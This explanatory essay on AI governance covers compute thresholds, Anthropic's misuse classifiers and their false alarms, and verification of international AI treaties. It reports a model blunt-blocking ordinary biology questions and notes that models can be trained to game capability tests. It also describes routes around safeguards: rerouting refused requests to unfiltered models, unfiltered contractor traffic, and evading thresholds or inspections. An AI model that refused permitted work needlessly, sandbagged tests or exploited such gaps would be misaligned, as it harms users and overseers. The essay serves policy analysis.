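Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. Companies plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute before they start, so a regulator can require tighter security during training. Cloud providers can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Developers also can't easily use much less compute without getting a weaker model, unless they find a more efficient method. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small companies. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute cost roughly $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

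They concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more danger, but none of these relationships is exact. They therefore want to use the threshold only to select models for scrutiny, and tests of those models' abilities to determine which protections they need. American environmental regulators similarly check a contaminant's concentration before starting a full risk assessment.

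This makes it worse to miss a dangerous model, which officials might then never examine, than to make the developer of a safe model do some unnecessary tests and paperwork. A first filter should therefore err on the side of a low threshold, provided that somebody has time to examine the models it catches.

A compute limit that bans models outright has to be much more accurate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four treaty proposals with such limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that such a limit works only if dangerous models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the limit stay harmless.

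### Hooker's objections, two years later

The best-known critic of these thresholds is Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab Cohere For AI. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She noted that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She added that better data and training methods were letting small models beat much larger ones, and that the laws left the rules for counting compute vague, making them easier for companies to game.

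Some of her examples are stronger than others. By the 6*ND* formula, Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with about a fifth of the training compute (7.2 × 10²³ operations against 3.8 × 10²⁴). But she also cites a much smaller model beating BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. BLOOM's developers trained it on only about 0.37 trillion tokens, so it took roughly half as much compute as Llama-3 8B despite having far more parameters. All these models are also well below the EU's threshold, so they are weak evidence about the frontier.

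Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed how the laws use thresholds, since crossing one mostly triggers reporting and testing. Later events have partly supported both sides. The Commission's guidelines have filled in many of the missing counting rules. President Trump revoked the American executive order that first used 10²⁶, but California adopted the same number.

Hooker worried that thresholds could have no practical effect, because in 2024 no deployed model met the American one and only a handful met the EU's. The EU now has the opposite problem. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross its 10²⁵ threshold within months. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* says the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice was drafted on the assumption that it would apply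 to about 5 to 15 companies, and cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. Hooker had also warned that a threshold set too low would select too many models, and that a fixed number would not suit such a fast-changing field.

### Capable models below the threshold, ordinary ones above

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, rivalled the best reasoning model that OpenAI then offered to the public. DeepSeek built it from an earlier model with 37 billion active parameters. Training that earlier model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Brundage took R1 as further evidence that superhuman AI would be easier and cheaper to build than most people think. A year later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time. It has 32 billion active parameters,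 and training it on about 30.5 trillion tokens took roughly 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations before reinforcement learning, about a seventeenth of California's threshold.

The two Llama models in the worked example show how arbitrary the threshold can be. Meta said in December 2024 that its newest 70-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the 405-billion-parameter one, yet only the larger model is above 10²⁵. R1 then outperformed both with about a tenth of the larger model's compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (February 2025) used a large amount of compute but did much worse on competition mathematics than the company's o3-mini, a small model trained to reason. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took more training compute than GPT-5, its more capable successor.

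These cases count against the claim in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. The claim still holds up fairly well as a rule of thumb, since R1 and Kimi K2.5 came close to the frontier but did not lead it. A threshold is therefore better at finding the first model to develop a dangerous ability than the models that soon match it with less compute, so, like audits of only the leading companies, it helps more against sabotage or escape than against misuse.

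Developers have several ways to get more ability out of each counted operation. One is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces answers and a smaller "student" learns from them. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how the student could become nearly as capable as the teacher and stay below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission counts the compute the teacher uses to write training data that is not public, but not the usually much larger amount used to train the teacher. The student can therefore escape the presumption, although the Commission could still designate it.

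Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, used little compute when Heim and Koessler wrote. They recommended counting only the initial large training run, because later training typically added about 1% to the total. But xAI said that for Grok 4, released in July 2025, it had run reinforcement learning on the same scale as the initial training, so their method would have missed about half the compute. The EU counts later training, and so does California, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

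Counting training compute is harder than applying the formula 6*ND*, which assumes 6 operations per parameter for each training token. Suppose a model writes ten attempts of equal length and learns from only the best one. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so each token the model learns from requires about 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter, more than four times what the formula gives. The Commission's guidelines require developers who generate training data to count the compute used on such discarded samples.

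A small amount of extra training can also make a large difference. DeepSeek reported that turning its earlier model into R1 took about 5% as much chip time as training the earlier model. The EU generally presumes that a company modifying another company's model has created a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company could therefore improve another company's model's reasoning by a comparable amount while staying well below that threshold.

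Many recent models also do better if they spend longer working on an answer. This uses compute each time someone runs the model, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold regimes it compares imposes a duty based on that compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the initial training can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. With a 20-fold gain, the 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example would perform like one trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold, even though its actual training compute would still be below Europe's.

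### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. If the requirement halves every *h* months, an ability that first took *C*₀ operations takes *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* months. With a halving time of eight months, the requirement falls to one eighth in two years, so an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁴, far below the EU's threshold.

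Estimates of the rate vary widely. The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures ability by the length of the tasks models can complete, and it includes gains from later training, which matter more than they used to. Its central estimate implies a halving time of 6.6 months. The Reason Foundation uses a halving time of 16 months, which researchers once measured for image recognition.

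| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Operations needed after two years, starting from 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2-fold | 12 months | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2024 study | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 8.0 × 10²³ |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10²³ |

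The best single guess is probably about threefold a year, or a halving every seven to eight months, but it deserves little weight. The 95% confidence interval in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. All these estimates rest on data from 2025 or earlier, before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so progress may now be faster. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured gain depends on training at ever larger scale. If so, a developer that stays below a fixed threshold would get less of it.

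The largest training runs have grown about 5-fold a year. After two years, a threshold set at the size of the largest run is 25 times too low to pick out the leading models. It also misses some models that can do what the leaders could do at the start, because matching them by then takes only an eighth as much computing.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. If governments fear a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, they should lower the threshold as methods improve, at least until society has better defences against it. If they fear unknown abilities that will appear first in the most advanced models, they should raise it. EU law leans towards the second aim. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level of ability. A model that counted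 as a systemic risk in 2024 could therefore lose that status because better models exist, even though it would still be as useful to an attacker as before.

### Three ways to repair the filter

The simplest fix is to change the number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. That would let a small staff concentrate on the leading companies, but Kimi K2.5, which is now slightly below the threshold, would then be below it by a factor of 17. Hooker prefers a threshold that automatically covers a fixed percentage of each year's models, ranked by several measures. It would never need a political decision, but it would select the same share of models regardless of how many were dangerous.

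Governments have been slow to make even simple updates. The AI Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. Experts and EU governments had asked for this by April 2026, but Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to it. In July the EU amended the Act and postponed many other duties but kept those for the largest models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September. California legislators removed a power for the attorney general to adjust the definition of a covered developer and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, starting in 2027. Companies like a stable number because they can plan around it, and this preference makes the number harder to change as it becomes less accurate.

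Testing what models can do would address the danger more directly than measuring compute. OpenAI has asked for national rules based on capabilities, as Lehane put it, and the EU can already use test results to designate a model. But regulators can run these tests only once there is a model to test, and they need experts, who are scarce. Developers can also train a model to do well or badly on a known test. The tests would be most useful for models just below the compute threshold. The EU already has a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, above which it generally treats a model that can generate language or images as general-purpose and requires basic documentation. Officials could give the strongest of these models a quick test, then thoroughly test any that did surprisingly well.

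The third option is to regulate companies. Brundage argued in 2025 that policymakers should pay more attention to a company's overall safety and security practices and less to the properties of individual systems. A company with a huge research budget would then still be covered even if it distilled a model to get below a threshold, or kept its best model for internal use. The list of covered companies would also change more slowly than the list of covered models.

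California does this only in part, because most of its duties apply only to companies with both a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Suppose each test catches 80% of dangerous developers and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, independently of the other. Requiring both catches 64% of the dangerous developers and flags 4% of the harmless ones, while requiring either one catches 96% and flags 36%. The real tests aren't independent, since rich companies buy more compute, but requiring both still produces fewer false alarms and more misses than using either test alone.

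Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory may have an extremely capable model and no products. Spending on AI development, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act used alongside revenue, would catch such a laboratory sooner. Other rules use the number of users. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the EU placed ChatGPT under stricter online safety rules in August 2026 because it had passed 45 million monthly users there. The number of users is a sensible test for illegal content or harm to children, but it would never catch an unreleased model.

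Tests that decide which companies to regulate miss small groups that adapt somebody else's open-weight model, so they work better as an addition to compute thresholds than as a replacement. A government could cover any company that spends heavily on AI development, keep a fairly low compute threshold for notification, and test a sample of the models below it. Whether a regulator could do this depends on how many people it can hire. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel told Taiwan's Central News Agency, in an interview published by UDN, that nobody yet knows how the Commission and its AI Office will supervise hundreds of models above 10²⁵. By 1 September 2026, a month after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had sent requests for information to about 30 AI companies.

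## Filters that block dangerous requests

Computing thresholds help regulators decide which models to focus on, but they don't stop anyone from asking those models for help with a weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but the training does not always work. Some developers therefore add a filter, a separate AI system called a classifier that reads the conversation and interrupts it if it looks dangerous.

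Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, after their "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic uses the rules to generate harmful and harmless conversations, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. The classifier checks the user's message, then keeps checking the answer as the main model writes it. It estimates how likely the exchange is to be harmful, and the system intervenes if the estimate is above a level Anthropic has chosen.

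A stricter filter lets fewer dangerous exchanges through (misses) but blocks more harmless ones (false alarms). A company can't eliminate both kinds of error, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question. Scientists making a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Malicious requests are rare, so most of the people blocked by even an accurate filter are innocent. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 10 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. A stricter setting would catch 99% and wrongly block 1%.

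| | Normal setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped, on average | 9.5 of 10 | 9.9 of 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Whether this is acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a false alarm wastes $10 of a user's time. The normal setting costs about $1,050 in false alarms for each malicious request it stops. The stricter setting adds 9,000 false alarms, which cost $90,000, and stops only 0.4 more malicious requests on average. That is $225,000 for each additional request stopped.

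If one malicious request in a million led to a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, stopping a malicious request would be worth $10 million on average, and even the stricter setting would be well worth its cost. If it were one in a billion, stopping a request would be worth $10,000, and only the normal setting would make sense. The $10 trillion figure is reasonable, since Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. But nobody has a good estimate of the probability.

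The calculation also assumes that a block is only a nuisance. A company can reasonably refuse a thousand harmless questions to stop nine or ten dangerous ones. But it needs other evidence before doing anything more serious, such as banning the customers who asked or reporting them to the police, because a thousand of them would be innocent.

### What the filters cost

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first prototype filter refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. Later versions needed much less extra computing.

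| Version | Harmless requests refused because of the filter | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | High | High |
| Updated version, February 2025 | 0.38% | 23.7% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | 0.05% | About 1% |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made its filters less expensive to run. A first check screens every exchange and needs little extra computation because it reuses calculations that the main model makes anyway. If an exchange looks suspicious, the system passes it to a more accurate classifier that needs more computation, instead of blocking it. The first check can therefore flag harmless exchanges quite often without users noticing. In an earlier two-stage version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newest version without finding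 a method that reliably defeated it, though Anthropic accepts that no defence is perfect.

Cunningham and colleagues compared some of the experimental versions fairly by setting each to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, then measuring how well it held up. This makes sense in research, but a company that chose its real setting this way would be deciding how many complaints it could tolerate and accepting whatever protection resulted.

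The averages also don't show which users are refused. If 1% of harmless requests concerned biology or chemistry, and all the false alarms fell on them, refusing 0.38% of all harmless requests would mean refusing 38% of those questions. Refusing 0.05% would mean refusing 5% of them, and a working biologist might be refused every day even at that rate.

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms than this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that users complained the filter had flagged questions about caterpillars, mitochondria and cancer research. Anthropic passes blocked questions to a less capable model, so users should still get an answer,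 though a weaker one. In August it retrained the filter, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 still could not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made it unusable for professional biology research.

Anthropic justified the blunt filter on the grounds that building a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This is 80/20 reasoning, and it shows that a filter can lead a developer to release a dangerous model sooner. The filter probably made Fable 5 much less risky than it would have been unprotected, but releasing it then instead of waiting added the risk from whatever the filter missed. In return, everyone outside biology could use the model sooner.

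### A precaution ahead of the evidence

When Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it acknowledged that it did not know whether the model needed them. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*) and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Anthropic wanted to develop and test them before they became essential. The filters were meant to prevent extended help with the whole process of making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, not to block single facts that anyone could look up.

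Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 was 2.8 times, or a score of 70%. The margin of error was 13 points, so the trial could not show whether the model had reached the threshold. Every participant made critical mistakes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, and only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind.

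Building a working weapon takes much more than a good written plan, and laboratory evidence has been less alarming. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky described a lack of compelling evidence despite a well-resourced randomised trial, whose results Anthropic had not yet published.

A published trial that included Anthropic's models shows how ambiguous such results can be. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks like those needed to make a virus from scratch. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five).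 With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The AI group did better on 16 of 17 separate steps, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Models have since improved a great deal, and the concern now extends beyond novices. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it thought the model fell below its threshold for new kinds of weapon. Two months later it said that Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, could give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere. These judgements rest on tests of the models' abilities, since nobody has tied a biological attack to either model.

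The filters may have prevented very little in their first year. But Anthropic had been running and improving them for about a year by the time its own tests pointed to a serious danger. A company that had waited for proof would have been starting at that point with something like the expensive prototype.

### Running a filter across a whole company

According to Karnofsky, making the filters even moderately robust took more than building a good classifier. Staff had to fit the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update them whenever the filters changed. They also had to handle complaints about false alarms and decide which customers could have exemptions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer held regular meetings across departments to coordinate the work.

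Karnofsky is unsure that the effort was worthwhile. He does not put novices with chemical or biological weapons in the very worst category of AI risk, but he thinks the experience will help with later defences against misuse. The published figure of 1% for extra computing excludes all of this labour, which a smaller company might find harder to afford than the computing.

The filter also has to cover the right traffic, and some gaps in coverage are deliberate. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, that a few hundred other users had them, and that government customers with security clearances could use Claude without the filters. These exemptions are reasonable because false alarms would hurt these users most, but an exempt account is more valuable to a thief, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for stolen credentials.

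Another gap was accidental. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on traffic from Anthropic's contractors, which totaled 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). When Anthropic disclosed this in August, it also raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests it checks, but checks only 90% of them, stops 85.5%. Testers who attack the classifier will never discover that the other 10% go unchecked, but an outside auditor with access to the company's systems might.

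### When other models have no filter

Even a perfect filter at Anthropic would cover only Anthropic's models. As with audits, an attacker can switch to an open-weight model or one from a less careful developer.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two cases. In May 2026, the company's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more dangerous. The request came from a platform serving scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers had built a system that redirected requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. In the other case, a researcher planning work on bird flu got help only from Anthropic's weakest Claude models, because the filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that help to be mainly clerical.

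A filter's value depends on how capable the best unprotected model is. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, 3% with the best unprotected model, and 5% with a leading model whose filter fails. A perfect filter on the leading model lowers the chance from 5% to 3%, which removes half of the risk that AI adds. Once an unprotected model is as capable as the leading one, the filter removes none of that risk. A strict filter is therefore most useful on the most capable model and adds very little on a mediocre one.

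The filter delays the danger until rival models catch up. If freely available help of this quality added a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, keeping it out of reach for nine months would avert about 1.5 percentage points of risk. After that, the risk would be the full 2% a year unless someone had used the nine months to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that rivals can match leading models within months, which suggests that the delay is short, although each new generation of models brings another delay.

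A filter can also alert a company to users it should worry about. The blocked grant application led Anthropic to investigate the platform, ban the accounts and share its findings with governments and other AI companies. Nobody gets this warning when someone uses a downloaded model. Most blocks are false alarms, so investigators need another reason to look closely. In this case, it was a link to a military research institute. The ban did not deter the operator, who was back within days. Bans would probably do more to deter the amateurs Anthropic had in mind in 2025, who have fewer ways to hide and would make more mistakes with a weaker model.

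Skilled researchers are harder for filters to handle. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a full grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and the filter let it through because the work had plausible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in such fields, and that advanced biological abilities could safely be offered only to approved users. It has since opened a verification programme for life scientists. Using the weaker measure seems to have led Anthropic to a stronger one by revealing the filter's limits.

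Competition still puts a careful company at a disadvantage. Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions over Fable 5's filter, and a rival with a looser filter could attract them. Anthropic has promised to keep protections of at least ASL-3 strength whatever its competitors do, as Williams and Freund note, but the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require any developer to run a filter. A law requiring filters would remove the disadvantage, and it should be easier to pass now that running one requires about 1% more computing rather than 24%. It would not affect models whose weights are already public.

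## Verifying an international agreement well enough

A country can require its own AI companies to filter dangerous requests, but it can't require this of companies abroad. To limit how powerful AI models become worldwide, governments would need an international agreement, and each would want evidence that the others were keeping it. Nuclear arms negotiators had the same problem. They could never be certain that a rival had hidden nothing, so they looked for a lower standard of verification that would still keep their countries safe.

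### The standard from arms control

In July 1969, before talks with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons, President Nixon told his chief negotiator that he would accept limits on American forces only if the United States could detect Soviet cheating "in sufficient time to protect our security interests" (*Letter From President Nixon*). He recognised that complete assurance might be impossible but wanted any remaining uncertainty to be reasonable.

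This standard became known as adequate verification. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing on a later treaty, defined it as verification that makes timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. To deploy a new missile, the Soviet Union would have to research, develop, test, produce and deploy it, and the United States had at least a fair chance of noticing each of the last four stages. Even if that chance were 50% at each stage, all four would escape notice about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). A major weapons programme also took at least ten years, which left plenty of time to respond.

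Critics thought this was too optimistic. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that the risk of discovery had not deterred Soviet violations, which were often militarily significant. President Reagan called for "effective" verification instead. His adviser Paul Nitze defined the term in a speech included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. This was close to the old definition, but the inspections were tougher.

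Nitze was defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Inspectors could count the missiles, watch their destruction, return to former bases at short notice and monitor a factory that had assembled them. Nitze admitted that the Soviets might still hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of preventing that, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors such access on American soil. But the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being noticed. William Colby, a former CIA director, agreed that the Soviets could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force", according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

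The inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were gone (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). Russia later built a new cruise missile that broke the treaty, and the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) reports that an American general confirmed Russia had begun to deploy it. HuffPost's *The INF Treaty and Russia's Challenge to U.S. Security* argued that the United States had detected the violation well before Russia could gain much from it. That was a success by Nitze's standard. But American pressure did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Ifft, in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014), thinks the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification regimes.

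### What inspectors could check now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, checking that known data centres do only what their owners declare and making sure there are no hidden ones. It describes six largely independent methods. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence) and could give some assurance fairly soon. The other three rely on equipment attached to AI chips or built into them. States could probably get around this equipment until researchers solve several difficult problems.

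The table adds other methods from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chip production and sales | Who owns the chips | Does not show how owners use them | Soon |
| Inspections of data centres | Which chips are at a known site | Invasive; no help with unknown sites | Now |
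| Electricity use | Large, constant loads | Factories and cryptocurrency mines can look similar | Now, for rough checks |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie convincingly | Soon |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and purchases | Other countries may not trust the evidence | Now |
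| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether a site ran only its declared work | Unsolved technical and security problems | After more research |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a developer trained a model as it declared, without exposing trade secrets | Covers only declared training | After more research |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip performed | No working prototype; owners could tamper with them | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread widely |

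Some of the unfinished methods would work like an audit of accounts. Suppose power meters show that a data centre performed about 100 units of computation in a month. Its owner declares 100 units of work, and inspectors rerun a random sample of that work on computers that both countries trust. If the results match, little computation is left over for a secret training run. If the owner can account for only 70 units, it has to explain the other 30. But a clever owner could invent fake work that passes the test, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

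The extra hardware might not be expensive. One design for metering chips would add less than 1% to the area of Nvidia's H100, the chip most of this research uses as its unit. The larger drawbacks are the development time and the loss of privacy and national control.

Hidden sites are a bigger problem than known ones. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for 100 secret sites with 10,000 chips each. American officials faced a similar doubt in 1988, when they argued over whether the Soviet Union had more missiles of one type than the 650 it had declared.

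Satellites are good at spotting the cooling equipment of large data centres. In one test, a classifier found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A government that wanted to hide a larger site would probably disguise it as an ordinary industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that putting it under the sea is possible but much harder.

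*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Tracking would work well for new chips, but it would not find those people have already bought.

### How much time a violator needs

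Nixon's phrase "in sufficient time" is the hardest part of the standard to apply to AI. Suppose inspections and other checks have a 30% chance of finding a secret project in each quarter, independently of earlier quarters. The chance of finding it within *n* quarters is then 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 94% for two years but only 51% for six months. Governments also need time to respond, so the last column leaves out anything found in the final three months.

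| Time the violator needs | Chance of discovery before it finishes | Chance of discovery at least three months before |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 51% | 30% |
| 1 year | 76% | 66% |
| 2 years | 94% | 92% |

The same inspections would be adequate against a slow violator but close to useless against a fast one. Checking every month, with the same 30% chance each time, would raise the chance of detection within six months from 51% to 88%. This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but they are not really, because inspectors who miss a site that looks like a warehouse may miss it again for the same reason.

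AI training can be fast. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40% of full speed. A hidden site with 10,000 of them would perform 10²⁴ operations in three days and reach 10²⁶, California's threshold, in about nine and a half months. With 100,000 chips, it would reach 10²⁶ in a month. Construction gives inspectors more time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months, still much less than the ten years for a Soviet weapons programme.

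A hidden AI model is also more useful than a hidden missile. Its owner can test it indoors and does not need to train troops or maintain bases. A trained model is a set of files that somebody can copy to another building, so inspectors may find the original site too late. An agreement on AI would have to catch most violators while they were still collecting chips, so sales records and informants would matter more than they did for missiles.

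How much a violator gains also depends on how far ahead its rivals are. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A secret Chinese project that gained three months would still leave China behind, while one that gained a year would put it ahead. A few small violations may therefore be tolerable if the danger is a rival's military advantage, but even one could be too many if the danger is an AI system that nobody can control.

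### The case for much stricter limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the second danger. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. Researchers at their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted a treaty to prevent it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would:

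- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and approve and monitor any above 10²²;
- ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites;
- ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify;
- impose sanctions on violators and, if those failed, disrupt their projects by other means.

People could keep using existing AI models, and developers could still make specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But the upper limit is only a tenth of the EU's threshold, and DeepSeek's R1 would have exceeded it by a factor of about four. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving misalignment problems.

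The limit is low because nobody can predict how much training would make a model dangerous, and Scher and colleagues would rather stop far too early than slightly too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control who runs it, which requires more intrusive measures than controlling who trains one.

The cap of 16 chips, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, makes the main limit very slow to break for anyone who stays under the cap. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

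The ban on research is the most unusual part. Scher and colleagues assume that research cuts the computation needed for any given ability to a third each year. A hidden store of 100 chips would need about 79 years to perform 10²⁶ operations today. After four years, the requirement would be 81 times smaller, and the same chips could train an equally capable model in about one year. A limit on computation alone would therefore fail gradually, as inspectors had to look for smaller and smaller sites. It could also fail suddenly because of a single discovery. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement to about a seventh by itself. Scher and colleagues think a ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

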